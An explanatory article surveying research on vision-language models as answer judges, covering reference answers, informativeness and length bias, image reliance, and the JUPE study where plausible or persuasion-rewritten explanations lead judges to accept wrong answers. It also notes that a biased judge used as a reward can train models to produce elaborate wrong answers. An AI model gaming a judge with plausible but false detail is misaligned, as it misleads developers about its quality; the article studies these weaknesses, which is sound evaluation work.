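# Multimodal judges with and without a reference answer, and what changes when the judge writes the reference itself

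## How a vision-language model judges an answer, and what a reference is

A vision-language model is an AI system that takes in images and text and replies in text. GPT-4o, Gemini and the open LLaVA models are examples. One of the most common tasks for these models is visual question answering, in which a user supplies a picture and a question about it, such as what a street sign means or which bar in a chart is tallest, and the model writes an answer. Researchers and developers also use these models to grade other models' answers. A model in that role is called a judge, and each answer it grades is called a candidate answer.

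To judge an answer about a picture, a vision-language model must read the picture correctly and assess the answer fairly. A detailed answer can mislead the judge about what the picture shows. One remedy is a reference, which is an answer that the judge compares with the candidates. A person can supply the reference, or the judge can write it. It is less obvious that a reference written by the judge should help, because a judge that misreads the picture may repeat the mistake in the reference.

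### Why models grade other models

A program can grade a one-word answer by matching it to an answer key, but free-form answers are harder to grade. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2024) argue in *MLLM-as-a-Judge* that older automatic metrics, which look for exact matches or calculate how similar two texts are, miss much of what separates a good long answer from a bad one. Human graders do better, but they are expensive and biased, and another team may not be able to reproduce their grades.

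*VL-RewardBench* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2024) lists three uses for model judges: measuring progress on benchmarks, picking out good examples for training data, and providing the reward in reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the judge serves as a reward model: it scores answers written by the model in training, and the training procedure makes high-scoring answers more likely. If the judge regularly rewards elaborate wrong answers, training will tend to make the model produce more of them. *Multimodal RewardBench* (Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad, 2025) calls reward models essential to training vision-language models.

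A judge can also improve answers without training. In best-of-N sampling, a model writes several answers to the same question and the judge picks one. Li and colleagues had a small open model, LLaVA-OneVision-7B, write eight answers to each question of a hard multi-subject test. When GPT-4o chose among the eight, accuracy rose from 35.7% to 52.5%.

### Judging one answer or two

In single-answer judging, the judge sees the image, the question, one candidate answer and grading instructions. It returns a verdict (accept or reject) or a score. Chen and colleagues' scoring prompt uses a scale from 1 to 5 and lists four criteria besides accuracy: relevance, comprehensiveness, creativity and granularity (level of detail).

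In pairwise judging, the judge sees two candidates, A and B, and returns the letter of the one it judges better. Some versions also allow a tie. The prompt usually asks for a short analysis before the verdict and tells the judge to ignore the answers' length and order. Li and colleagues also reduce the effect of order by running each comparison five times with the order shuffled and taking the majority verdict.

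Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) described drawbacks of each format for text-only judges in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of models, so ten models need 45 comparisons per question, versus ten single grades. Single grades can miss small differences between answers, and they may shift more when the judge changes. The two formats can also disagree. In their survey *LLMs-as-Judges*, Li, Dong and colleagues (2024) warn that an answer that scores 5 may still lose a direct comparison against one that scores 4.

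The usual measure of a pairwise judge is its accuracy, and here accuracy means agreement with human labels. Zou, Sridhar and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing*, write each test item as a question *Q*, an image *I*, the answer *y^c* that people chose and the answer *y^r* that they rejected. The judge *f* receives all four, with no sign of which answer people chose. Over *N* items,

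$$\mathrm{Acc} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\{f(Q_i, I_i, y_i^c, y_i^r) = y_i^c\}$$

where the term in the sum is 1 when the judge picks the human choice and 0 otherwise. Random picking gives 50%, or about 33% if a tie is a third option. For single scores, researchers typically report the correlation between the judge's scores and human ones. For accept-or-reject verdicts they need to know which candidates are right, and can then count the judge's errors on right and wrong answers separately.

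A judge can lose accuracy because it is wrong about the picture, because it weighs detail and correctness differently from the people who made the labels, or because a label is mistaken.

### Three sources of a reference

A reference-free judge receives the image, the question and the candidate answers. A reference-guided judge also receives a reference answer, which can come from one of three sources.

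A supplied reference comes from a person, another model or a dataset's answer key. An own-answer reference is the judge's attempt at the question, written without using the candidates. To make a corrected-candidate reference, the judge corrects the candidates against the image and merges the results into one text. Zou and colleagues, who propose this method, call the merged text an anchor.

An invented example shows the differences. A photograph shows a table with two white cups beside a teapot, a blue cup near the edge and a small glass bowl on a plate. The question is "How many cups are on the table?" Candidate A correctly answers, "There are three cups on the table." Candidate B incorrectly answers, "There are four cups on the table: two white ones beside the teapot, a blue one near the edge and a glass one on the plate." In the table below, a call is a single query to the judge, which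 keeps no memory of earlier calls.

| Setting | What the judge sees |
|---|---|
| Single-answer, reference-free | The photograph, the question and candidate B, with an instruction to accept or reject it. |
| Pairwise, reference-free | The photograph, the question and candidates A and B, with an instruction to pick the better one. |
| Pairwise, supplied reference | The photograph, the question, A and B, plus "Reference answer: 3", taken from the dataset. |
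| Pairwise, own-answer reference | First call: the photograph and the question only. The judge writes "There are three cups on the table." Second call: the photograph, the question, A and B, plus that sentence as the reference answer. |
| Pairwise, corrected-candidate reference | First call: the photograph, the question, A and B, with an instruction to correct both answers and merge them. The judge writes "There are three cups on the table: two white ones beside the teapot and a blue one near the edge. The glass object on the plate is a bowl." Second call: the photograph, the question, A and B, plus that text as the reference answer. |

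A judge can use a reference in the same way when it evaluates one answer instead of two. The judge is given the image in every row, so a reference supplements the image rather than replacing it.

The supplied reference is the only one that doesn't depend on the judge's own reading of the photograph. But it requires somebody to have already answered the question, so it isn't available for much of the material that people want judges to evaluate.

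The own-answer reference requires one extra call and no answer key. Candidate B cannot influence it, because the judge counts the cups without seeing B. But it covers only what the judge mentioned. In the example, it includes the number of cups but no details about a teapot or a blue cup, so it doesn't help the judge check those.

The corrected-candidate reference does cover them, since it starts from everything the candidates claim, but the judge has read "four cups" before it writes anything. The correction prompt of Zou and colleagues warns the judge that the candidates may be wrong, and asks it to remove claims that the image doesn't support and note why. Their judging prompt then introduces the merged text as "a reliable and accurate reference answer". If the glass cup is still in the text after the correction step, the judge sees it again in the second call under that description.

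### The precedent in MT-Bench

This kind of reference-guided judging was used with text before images. Zheng and colleagues described it in 2023 in the paper that introduced MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions for text-only chatbots. They presented pairwise comparison, single-answer grading and reference-guided grading as variants that can be used separately or together.

They turned to references because GPT-4, their main judge, sometimes approved wrong answers to math problems that it could solve. In one example, a customer buys five books at $20, three at $30 and two at $45, which comes to $280. One candidate answered $115 and the other $295. When GPT-4 was asked only the question, it answered $280. As the judge, it calculated the three subtotals correctly as $100, $90 and $90, but wrote their sum as $295 and declared the second candidate correct.

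Zheng and colleagues tried two remedies. The first was a chain-of-thought prompt, which tells the judge to solve the problem step by step before it compares the answers. The judge does both in a single call, so it sees the candidate answers while solving the problem, and in many cases GPT-4 repeated their exact mistake. The second was to have GPT-4 answer the question in a separate call and then show it that answer as a reference.

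GPT-4 judged pairs of answers to ten mathematics questions, written by two small models, LLaMA-13B and Vicuna-13B. It judged each pair in both orders, which made 20 judgments per prompt. It called an incorrect answer correct in 14 of the 20 judgments with the default prompt, 6 with the chain-of-thought prompt and 3 with the reference.

The drop from 14 to 3 is large even for a test this small. The gap between 6 and 3 is three verdicts, too few to say how much better a separate call is than solving the problem in place. The test counted only wrong answers that GPT-4 approved, so it cannot show whether the reference led GPT-4 to reject correct ones.

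Later papers don't always describe this result accurately. Zou and colleagues cite it among earlier work that gives judges ground-truth references, which they contrast with the self-generated references they use. But the reference in the mathematics test was the judge's own answer, so self-generated references date back to at least 2023. The Arena-Hard judge, one of the text-only judges in *JudgeBench* (2024), is also prompted to write its own reference answer before it analyses the two candidates.

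### The two benchmarks

Much of the evidence on image judges comes from two collections of human-labelled comparisons.

MLLM-as-a-Judge, a 2024 benchmark by Chen and colleagues, contains 4,414 image-instruction pairs drawn from 14 existing datasets. The pairs include photographs, charts, mathematics problems, web pages and text in several languages. Six vision-language models, including GPT-4V and Gemini, wrote about 17,000 answers. The benchmark has three tasks: scoring one answer from 1 to 5, comparing two answers with ties allowed, and ranking a batch of answers. Six of the paper's authors made the labels, under instructions to disregard an answer's length, its position and the name of the model that wrote it.

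GPT-4V came closest to the human labels. It agreed with them on 77.3% of pairs excluding ties and 63.6% including ties, but its scores for individual answers correlated with human scores at only 0.49 (1 would be perfect). Later work, including that of Zou and colleagues, has mostly used pairwise comparison.

VL-RewardBench is smaller and much harder by design. Li and colleagues first released it in late 2024, and it appeared at the computer vision conference CVPR in 2025. It has 1,250 pairs from seven datasets:

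- 749 pairs test for hallucination, meaning claims about things that are not in the image.
- 318 pairs test reasoning, on mathematics and on subject knowledge.
- 183 pairs are general requests.

For the hallucination and general pairs, Li and colleagues ran four small vision-language models as judges over a large pool of existing comparisons and kept only the 3,785 pairs that all four got wrong. Human checkers then removed mislabeled pairs, ambiguous cases and poor images, leaving 932 pairs. For the reasoning pairs, commercial models wrote the answers, GPT-4o drafted the labels, and people checked them against the known solutions. Li and colleagues paired two of these answers only if their word counts differed by less than 10%.

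Because the pairs in VL-RewardBench were picked for their difficulty, its scores are a poor guide to how often a judge errs in ordinary use. The best judges in the original paper, Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o, averaged about 62% across the three categories, but the Gemini models scored above 95% on pairs drawn at random from the same kinds of task. Scores well below 50% also need care. Qwen2-VL-7B scored 19.1% on the hallucination pairs, but it was one of the four models whose mistakes were used to choose which pairs to include.

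The labels also have problems. On a sample of 100 pairs, the annotators of VL-RewardBench reached an average kappa of 0.70 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). Zou and colleagues report many labelling errors in the benchmarks they used. For one VL-RewardBench question about how many flags are visible, the answer labelled as better is 27, although the picture clearly shows many more. They manually corrected the errors they found, then ran their tests on 7,756 pairs from MLLM-as-a-Judge and 1,247 from VL-RewardBench. Their accuracy figures measure agreement with these revised labels, so they are not directly comparable with the figures in the two original papers.

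## Preferring the more informative answer over the correct one

Zou and colleagues begin with a photograph of a park bench and a question asking for the park's name. Candidate A correctly replies that the picture does not show the name. Candidate B gives a name and falsely claims that it appears on the bench. Human annotators chose A, but a vision-language model acting as judge under the same grading instructions chose B. Yet when the same model received only the photograph and the question, it answered that nothing in the picture indicates the park's name.

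In another of their examples, Phi-4-multimodal, a small open model, compared two descriptions of a black cat lying on a laptop. It chose the description with a silver laptop and criticised the other for leaving out the silver color. The laptop is black, and Phi-4 called it black in its own description of the picture.

In both cases the wrong answer is more informative than the right one. Zou and colleagues call a judge's tendency to pick such answers informativeness bias. In the first half of their paper, they measure it in judges released between 2023 and 2025, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and several open models.

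### How the bias is measured

Zou and colleagues define informativeness as "how richly an answer goes beyond a minimal reply", for instance by adding explanations, facts or context. The criteria in common judging prompts are accuracy, helpfulness, relevance, depth and level of detail. Zou and colleagues leave out accuracy and treat the other four as informativeness, because a reader can assess them without the image.

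They then gave GPT-4o each question and its two candidate answers, without the image, and asked which answer was more informative. The prompt told GPT-4o to ignore factual correctness and did not allow ties. Comparing its choices with the human labels splits the benchmark into two groups:

- In *aligned* pairs, people preferred the more informative answer.
- In *misleading* pairs, people preferred the less informative answer. The park bench pair belongs here.

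(Zou and colleagues call these the informativeness-driven and correctness-driven subsets.) Informativeness bias is the difference between a judge's accuracy on the two groups:

$$\mathrm{IB} = \mathrm{Acc}_{\text{aligned}} - \mathrm{Acc}_{\text{misleading}}$$

A judge that always picks the more informative answer is right on 100% of aligned pairs and 0% of misleading pairs, so its bias is 100 points. A perfect judge has a bias of zero, but so does a judge that flips a coin, since it is right on 50% of the pairs in both groups. Bias therefore needs to be read together with accuracy.

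Length bias is defined similarly, as the judge's accuracy when people preferred the longer answer minus its accuracy when they preferred the shorter one. The table gives the results on the MLLM-as-a-Judge benchmark, with accuracies in percent and biases in percentage points.

| Judge | Accuracy, aligned pairs | Accuracy, misleading pairs | Informativeness bias | Length bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
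| GPT-4o | 85.3 | 26.3 | 59.0 | 32.9 |
| Llama-3.2-Vision-90B | 82.2 | 29.3 | 52.9 | 26.7 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B | 80.4 | 33.3 | 47.1 | 25.8 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 79.9 | 39.3 | 40.6 | 9.9 |
| Phi-4-multimodal | 68.6 | 39.1 | 29.5 | 19.3 |

LLaVA-1.6-34B had a bias of 60.2 points, slightly larger than GPT-4o's. The results on VL-RewardBench were similar, at 58.6 points for GPT-4o, 55.4 for Llama and 31.6 for Gemini-2.5-Flash.

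GPT-4o was correct on 26.3% of misleading pairs and picked the more informative answer in the other 73.7%. On aligned pairs, it picked the more informative answer 85.3% of the time. It was therefore only about 12 points more likely to choose the more informative answer when people had preferred that answer than when they had rejected it.

### Why overall accuracy hides the problem

Misleading pairs make up about 32% of MLLM-as-a-Judge. If *p* is their share, a judge's overall accuracy is

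$$\mathrm{Acc} = (1-p)\,\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{aligned}} + p\,\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{misleading}}$$

For GPT-4o this gives 0.68 × 85.3 + 0.32 × 26.3 = 66.4%, which matches its measured accuracy apart from rounding. If half the pairs were misleading, the same two accuracies would give 0.5 × 85.3 + 0.5 × 26.3 = 55.8%. When Zou and colleagues discarded aligned pairs until the two groups were equal in size, the judges' accuracy fell to around 55%.

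The mix also affects which judge scores best. GPT-4o scores about one point higher than LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B on the original benchmark, but by the formula it would score about one point lower when the groups are equal.

Zou and colleagues write that the balanced mix better reflects the judges' real performance, but that depends on where people use the judges. Nobody has shown that half of the comparisons in ordinary use are misleading, and the share could be lower than 32%. It could be higher, for example, when a judge provides the reward in training and the model being trained has learned to add impressive details. The two separate accuracies are more useful than either average, because a user can combine them in the proportion that fits the task.

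People preferred the answer GPT-4o marked as more informative in 68% of pairs, so a rule that always picks that answer would score 68% without using the image. None of the eight judges that Zou and colleagues tested did better with ordinary prompting. The best, Gemini-2.5-Pro, scored 67.6%.

### Is it just a preference for length?

Informative answers are usually longer, and judges favor long answers. *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models* (2023) found that GPT-4 almost always chose the longer of two texts when the lengths differed greatly. The study cautioned that the longer texts may have been better.

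In the table above, every judge's length bias is 10 to 31 points smaller than its informativeness bias. Zou and colleagues also tried to remove length as a factor. They had GPT-4o lengthen the shorter answer in each pair through repetition or padding, without adding information, and then kept only the pairs whose answers differed by no more than five words.

Informativeness bias decreased but remained large. On MLLM-as-a-Judge, it fell from 59.0 to 44.6 points for GPT-4o, from 52.9 to 40.2 for Llama, from 40.6 to 33.7 for Gemini-2.5-Flash, and from 60.2 to 36.7 for LLaVA-1.6-34B. On VL-RewardBench, the four judges' final bias was between 26.0 and 45.5 points.

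Length explains part of the bias, but the remainder may be somewhat overstated because padding makes an answer worse to read. The padded answer will usually be the correct one in misleading pairs and the one people rejected in aligned pairs. A judge that dislikes repetition would therefore lose accuracy on misleading pairs and gain it on aligned pairs, and both changes increase the measured bias. Zou and colleagues also call informativeness bias the root cause of length bias, but this experiment cannot establish that.

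Recent work on text-only judges gives mixed results on length:

- In *Reliability without Validity* (2026), all 21 judges had a verbosity bias below 0.011 on MT-Bench. The largest value, 0.010, belonged to GPT-4o-mini.
- In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026), the verbosity effect was 16 points for GPT-3.5 Turbo but at most 3 points for newer judges.
- In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), GPT-4o-mini favored longer answers by 11.3 points more than human annotators did. When people called a pair a tie and the judge did not, judges picked the longer answer 68.7% of the time.

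GPT-4o-mini has almost no length bias in one of these studies and a substantial one in another, so the result depends heavily on the test. *Judging the Judges* (2026) helps explain why by separating length from content, adding filler to some answers and truncating others. Three of the five judges favored the padded answers and a Claude model slightly disfavored them, but all five could recognise a complete answer when the alternative was truncated.

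None of these tests includes a picture that could contradict the extra material. A judge may have stopped rewarding filler but still reward an added false fact.

### Can the measure be trusted?

Human annotators have an informativeness bias of exactly zero because their labels define the better answer, which makes their accuracy 100% in both groups. The measure therefore compares judges with these particular annotators, who may have biases of their own. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) found that human preference scores give too little weight to factual errors, and that people prefer answers written more assertively.

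Zou and colleagues found an example in VL-RewardBench. The question asks which way to push a red car to bring it closer to an American flag. Annotators preferred a long answer that places the flag to the right of the car but concludes that the car should go left. When a judge makes the same mistake as the annotators, the pair counts as aligned, which hides some of the bias.

Random labelling errors have the opposite effect. Suppose that the more informative answer is truly better in 750 of 1,000 pairs, and that annotators mislabel 10% of all pairs. The misleading group then loses 25 of its 250 pairs and gains 75 from the aligned group, so a quarter of its 300 pairs have the wrong label, compared with under 4% in the aligned group. A judge that answers those 75 pairs correctly is marked wrong on all of them. Zou and colleagues reviewed the labels by hand before measuring the bias, which should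 reduce this problem, but some labels therefore reflect the researchers' own judgment.

The split also relies on GPT-4o's labels for which answer is more informative. To check these labels, Zou and colleagues had people label 100 pairs from each benchmark using the text alone. The human labels matched GPT-4o's on 91% of the MLLM-as-a-Judge pairs and 94% of the VL-RewardBench pairs, with kappas of 0.82 and 0.88. GPT-4o is also one of the judges, and it may favor the same answers in both roles for reasons unrelated to informativeness. But this cannot be the main explanation for the bias, because LLaVA-1.6-34B did none of the labelling and its bias is just as large.

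It is less clear what the labels measure. GPT-4o's instructions also include whether an answer clearly addresses the user's intent and avoids unnecessary details. An answer could count as more informative because it is definite, like candidate B in the park bench example, rather than because it contains more detail.

Misleading pairs may also be harder than aligned pairs. In many aligned pairs both answers could be correct, and the judge only has to identify the more informative one. In a misleading pair it usually has to find an error by checking the picture. Zou and colleagues expect an unbiased judge to do equally well on both groups, but a judge that perceives images poorly would also do worse on misleading pairs, even if it had no preference for detail.

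Difficulty alone cannot explain the results, however. A judge that could not tell which answer was right, and had no other preference, would score about 50%. All five judges in the table scored below 40% on misleading pairs, so they are biased towards the wrong answer. This could happen even if a judge doesn't detect the error, because choosing the fuller answer is a reasonable guess when neither seems wrong, and on this benchmark that guess is right about two times in three. Zou and colleagues say that judges are misled even when they can answer correctly, but they support this with individual examples and don't count how often it happens.

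To check whether the result depends on a few unusual pairs, they recalculated the biases on 160 combinations of random subsamples, keeping between 40% and 100% of each group. The values varied little, which rules out sampling noise as the main cause, but this check cannot detect a problem that affects all the pairs in a group.

### Do judges ignore the image?

Zou and colleagues also ran the judges without the image. The image reliance score is the accuracy that the image adds:

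$$\mathrm{IRS} = \mathrm{Acc}_{\text{with image}} - \mathrm{Acc}_{\text{without image}}$$

GPT-4o scored 66.5% on MLLM-as-a-Judge with the image and 65.5% without it, an image reliance score of about 1 point. Scores for the six judges tested ranged from −1.0 to 2.9 points, and two judges did slightly better without the image. On VL-RewardBench, scores ranged from 1.9 to 4.0 points. The researchers conclude that judges are "nearly blind to images".

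The benchmarks are part of the explanation. If a judge can pick the right answer from the text, the image adds little. *The Devil Is in the Details* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2025) reports an extreme case from reward models trained on three datasets of human or automatic preferences about images. On one dataset, POVID, a model that never saw an image reached 99.5% accuracy, compared with 100% for a model that did. POVID's bad answers were made by inserting false details into good ones, and a model could learn to spot the insertions from the wording. Accuracy stayed high after the researchers balanced the lengths of the good and bad answers.

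They also tested reward models on datasets from other sources, where models trained with images were on average 39.5 points less accurate on pairs that a text-only model got wrong than on pairs it got right. The gap resembles informativeness bias, but splitting the pairs this way does not require a definition of informativeness.

Text cues don't fully account for the low scores that Zou and colleagues found. Without the image, GPT-4o got 34.5% of the MLLM-as-a-Judge pairs wrong, so adding the image could have raised its accuracy by up to 34.5 points, but it raised it by one point.

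That single point is an average, however, and can conceal larger effects in opposite directions. Zou and colleagues report that the image helps more on misleading pairs than on aligned pairs. They also report that informativeness bias is up to 18.6 points larger without the image. They present these as two findings, but they are the same one, because the definitions imply that

$$\mathrm{IB}_{\text{without image}} - \mathrm{IB}_{\text{with image}} = \mathrm{IRS}_{\text{misleading}} - \mathrm{IRS}_{\text{aligned}}$$

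A hypothetical judge could have an overall image reliance score of 1 point and still clearly be using the image. If 32% of the pairs in a benchmark are misleading and the judge's score is 18.6 points higher on those pairs than on aligned ones, the image raises its accuracy by nearly 14 points on misleading pairs and lowers it by about 5 on aligned pairs.

Khanbayov and Kurban (2026) also object, in *A Low Grounding Score Is Not an Ungrounded Judge*, that a judge may react to the absence of an image without having paid much attention to its content. They name the study by Zou and colleagues in making this objection. In their experiments, four commercial judges changed their verdict in 77% of cases when the image was blank, but in only 57% when it was replaced with an unrelated one. Four open models showed the opposite pattern, changing their verdict in 24% of cases with a blank image and 41%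 with an unrelated one.

Khanbayov and Kurban also tested whether judges use the image. They wrote pairs of explanations that differed in one claim about the image, true in one version and false in the other. On their two larger datasets, judges scored the true version higher more than half the time in 15 of 18 judge-dataset combinations. A judge that ignored the image should not exceed half. GPT-4o averaged 65% across all four datasets, and Gemini-3.5-Flash, the newest model they tested, averaged 87%.

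Judges also depend on images when the text gives no clue to the answer. For *VisionQ* (2026), Vu, Nguyen and colleagues collected 309 questions that show the outputs of several computer vision methods side by side and ask which is best on some criterion, such as sharpness. With the real images, the six judges they examined closely scored between about 45% and 69%. With blank images or images from another question, all six scored between 27% and 33%, where chance was 32%.

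These results suggest that judges can use images but rely little on them when the candidate answers already point to a winner.

### MM-JudgeBias

*MM-JudgeBias* (Lee, Park and Im, 2026) tests the same weakness in single-answer judging, using 1,804 items built from 29 existing datasets. Gemini-2.5-Pro wrote new questions for the images, and 12 human reviewers rejected any that could be answered without seeing the image. This avoids much of the problem with text cues described above.

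A judge scores each response from 1 to 10. The researchers then change the question or the image and have the judge score the same response again. The score should fall if the change removes or replaces information the judge needs, and otherwise stay the same.

For changes that should lower the score, they calculate bias-deviation. If *y* is the original score and *ŷ* is the new one, it is the average of

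$$\frac{\max(y-\hat{y},\,0)}{y-1}$$

over responses that originally scored above 1. A fall from 9 to 1 counts as 1, a fall from 9 to 5 counts as 0.5, and no fall counts as 0. For harmless changes they use bias-conformity, which is 1 when the score stays the same and decreases as it moves in either direction. Higher is better on both measures.

| Change | What should happen | Average result |
|---|---|---|
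| Black image in place of the real one | Score falls | 0.287 |
| Question removed | Score falls | 0.317 |
| Black image and question removed | Score falls | 0.547 |
| Unrelated image | Score falls | 0.516 |
| Unrelated question | Score falls | 0.976 |
| Image description added to the question | Score stays the same | 0.856 |
| Unrelated image added to a text-only task | Score stays the same | 0.905 |
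| Image rotated, recolored or otherwise altered | Score stays the same | 0.835 |
| Question or keyword printed on the image | Score stays the same | 0.874 |

The 26 models almost always lowered the score when the response did not fit the question, but were much less likely to do so when the image was missing. In one case, the question required adding up figures from a financial report, which the researchers had replaced with a photograph of elephants. The judge noted that the picture was unrelated, wrote that this did not affect the task, and graded the response on its internal consistency.

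The averages hide large differences between models. With a black image, GPT-4.1 mini scored 0.049, GPT-5.1 scored 0.192, Claude Opus 4.5 with extended reasoning scored 0.680 and Gemini-3-Pro scored 0.912. All but GPT-4.1 mini were their companies' newest models in late 2025, so general ability does not guarantee that a judge will check the image.

The judges had to give a number even when no sensible grade was possible, so Lee and colleagues repeated the test on three judges with the option to answer "N/A". When both the image and the question were missing, GPT-5 mini used this option 87% of the time and Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking 96%, so their poor results in that condition came largely from the scoring format. But when only the image was missing, they used it 9% and 16% of the time. LLaVA-Critic-7B, a model trained specifically for judging, rarely used it in either case (20% and 5%).

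Instructions to examine the question, image and response one by one helped somewhat. They raised GPT-5 mini's result with a black image from 0.111 to 0.372, but made its scores slightly less stable under harmless changes.

MM-JudgeBias shows that many judges give high scores to claims they cannot check, but it does not measure informativeness bias because its main test never compares a detailed answer with a brief one. In a smaller experiment with 200 items, Lee and colleagues padded responses with redundant sentences and asked five judges to choose between the padded and original versions. Padding swayed the judges more than the order of the answers did, and some judges strongly favored the padded version.

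## How a plausible explanation makes a judge accept a wrong answer

Models usually explain their answers, and a judge that grades the reply reads the explanation too. When the answer is wrong, the explanation supports a mistake. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, measured how this affects single-answer judging. They kept the image, the question and the candidate answer fixed and changed only the explanation. This is a cleaner experiment than tests of informativeness bias, which compare two different answers.

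The judges accepted more wrong answers when those answers came with a plausible explanation. Cai and colleagues call this plausibility capture. The judges also accepted more right answers, so their overall accuracy hardly changed.

### The JUPE benchmark

JUPE, short for Judge Under Plausible Explanation, contains 250 questions from six existing datasets of medical images, charts and pictures that tend to provoke hallucinations. The researchers first gave a larger pool to GPT-5.4 with extended thinking and dropped every question that it answered wrongly or flagged as ambiguous, mislabelled or poorly illustrated.

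The main set has 180 of the remaining questions. GPT-5.4 mini, a smaller model, got 84 of them right and 96 wrong. The other 70 are easy questions that at most one screening model got wrong. Natural mistakes on these are rare, so the researchers told GPT-5.4 mini to invent a plausible wrong answer to each and support it with convincing reasoning.

Each answer in the main set appears under six conditions. In the examples below, the question is which country in a chart ends with the second-lowest GDP per person, and the candidate answer is Ethiopia.

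| Explanation | How it was made | Example |
|---|---|---|
| None | The judge sees only the answer. | "Ethiopia" |
| Plain | GPT-5.4 mini justifies the answer afterwards. | At the right edge of the chart, Pakistan is lowest and Ethiopia is just above it. |
| Chain of thought | GPT-5.4 mini writes its reasoning together with the answer. | Much the same, with approximate values read from the chart. |
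| Persuasive | GPT-5.4 mini rewrites the chain of thought using one of 41 persuasion techniques. | The same reading, presented as the standard that everyone would agree on. |
| Empty | A fixed text that fits any question. | Several "key visual elements" are relevant, but the text names none. |
| Borrowed | The chain of thought from another question in the same domain. | Tajikistan's share of disease burden rose by half a percentage point. |

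The plain, chain-of-thought and persuasive explanations are 80–100 words long. The instructions for the plain and persuasive ones forbade invented visual details, although an explanation of a wrong answer must contain an error somewhere. Human raters scored a sample of the texts on how well they read as reasoning for the answer. The chain-of-thought and persuasive explanations averaged about 4.5 out of 5, and the empty and borrowed ones about 1.9.

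Fourteen models served as judges. Eight were open models with 2 to 32 billion parameters, from the Qwen3-VL, InternVL3.5 and Gemma 3 families. The six commercial models were three Gemini models, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.6 Luna. Each judge saw no reference answer and chose one of four verdicts, from "definitely incorrect" to "definitely correct". The two "incorrect" verdicts count as rejections.

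Cai and colleagues set each judge's reasoning to the lowest level its company allows. GPT-5.4 answered every question in the benchmark correctly during screening, when it used extended thinking, but only 58.9% of the main set with reasoning switched off. The 14 judges averaged 52.1%. The results therefore describe judges using minimal reasoning on questions that many of them could not reliably answer that way.

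### What the explanations changed

The correct rejection rate is the share of wrong answers that a judge rejects, and the incorrect rejection rate is the share of right answers that it rejects. A good judge has a high value for the first and a low value for the second. These are the averages over the 14 judges, in percent:

| Explanation | Correct rejection rate | Incorrect rejection rate |
|---|---|---|
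| None | 42.4 | 23.3 |
| Plain | 29.7 | 12.6 |
| Chain of thought | 28.6 | 11.7 |
| Persuasive | 29.9 | 12.6 |
| Empty | 45.5 | 25.1 |
| Borrowed | 74.5 | 54.0 |

Even without an explanation, the judges accepted more than half of the wrong answers. Adding a plausible explanation lowered the rejection rate by 12.5 to 13.8 points for wrong answers and by 10.7 to 11.6 points for correct ones.

Plausible explanations also changed verdicts that the judges had given with confidence. When a plausible explanation was attached, judges accepted 36–39% of the wrong answers they had called "definitely incorrect". Some of these reversals are noise, because the researchers shuffled the order of the four options each time. With the empty text, which offers no support for the answer, judges accepted 10%.

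Overall accuracy fell by less than 2 points, from 58.3% to between 56.4% and 56.7%, because the judges accepted more right answers, which nearly offset the extra wrong ones they accepted. The effect on accuracy depends on the share of wrong answers in the set. With the average rates for plain explanations, accuracy would fall from about 49% to 41% if 80% of the answers were wrong, but would rise from about 70% to 76% if 20% were wrong, even though the judges would miss more errors.

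Explanations can inflate a judge's estimate of how good a model is. GPT-5.4 mini answered 46.7% of the main set correctly. On average, the judges accepted about 67% of its answers when they came without explanations and about 78% when they came with plain ones. A developer who relied on the judges would overrate the model by about 20 points without explanations and by more than 30 with them.

The averages cover very different judges:

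| Judge | Correct rejection, no explanation | Correct rejection, plain | Incorrect rejection, no explanation | Incorrect rejection, plain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 61.5 | 67.7 | 9.5 | 10.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 28.1 | 38.5 | 22.6 | 16.7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 40.6 | 33.0 | 6.1 | 7.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 35.4 | 27.1 | 9.5 | 8.3 |
| Gemma 3-27B | 40.6 | 30.2 | 33.3 | 17.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 43.8 | 26.0 | 27.4 | 9.5 |
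| InternVL3.5-8B | 41.7 | 10.4 | 19.0 | 4.8 |

The rate at which judges correctly rejected wrong answers fell by about 20 points on average for the open models and by 4 to 13 points for four of the six commercial ones. It rose for Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna under all three kinds of plausible explanation. The figures for any single judge are rough because there were only 96 wrong answers, so the 6-point rise for Gemini 3.1 Pro represents six answers.

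### Signal detection theory

When both rejection rates fall together, the judge may have become worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, or it may simply accept more readily. Psychologists use signal detection theory to distinguish the two. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999), whose formulas Cai and colleagues use, gives the example of radiologists who classified the same X-rays differently. Researchers found that they disagreed because some needed less evidence than others before they reported disease.

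The theory treats each decision as a comparison between the strength of the evidence and a fixed threshold called the criterion. For a judge, the strength of the evidence is how correct the candidate answer appears overall. The judge accepts the answer if this exceeds the criterion and rejects it otherwise.

Right answers will appear more correct than wrong ones on average, but the evidence varies from case to case. Some wrong answers look good and some right ones look doubtful. The theory describes the evidence with two overlapping bell curves, one for wrong answers and a second, further up the scale, for right answers. Two measures then describe the judge:

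- Discriminability, written *d′*, is the distance between the centers of the two curves, in standard deviations. At zero the judge cannot tell right from wrong answers at all.
- The criterion measure, written *c*, is the position of the threshold relative to the point halfway between the two centers. A negative value means that the judge leans towards accepting.

Suppose the curve for wrong answers is centered on 0 and the curve for right answers on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. If the threshold is at 0.5, Stanislaw and Todorov calculate that the observer accepts 93% of the right cases and 31% of the wrong ones. *d′* is 2, and *c* is −0.5 because the threshold lies half a standard deviation below the midpoint between the curves. Lowering the threshold raises both acceptance rates and leaves *d′* unchanged. Accepting more right answers and fewer wrong ones requires reducing the overlap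 of the curves.

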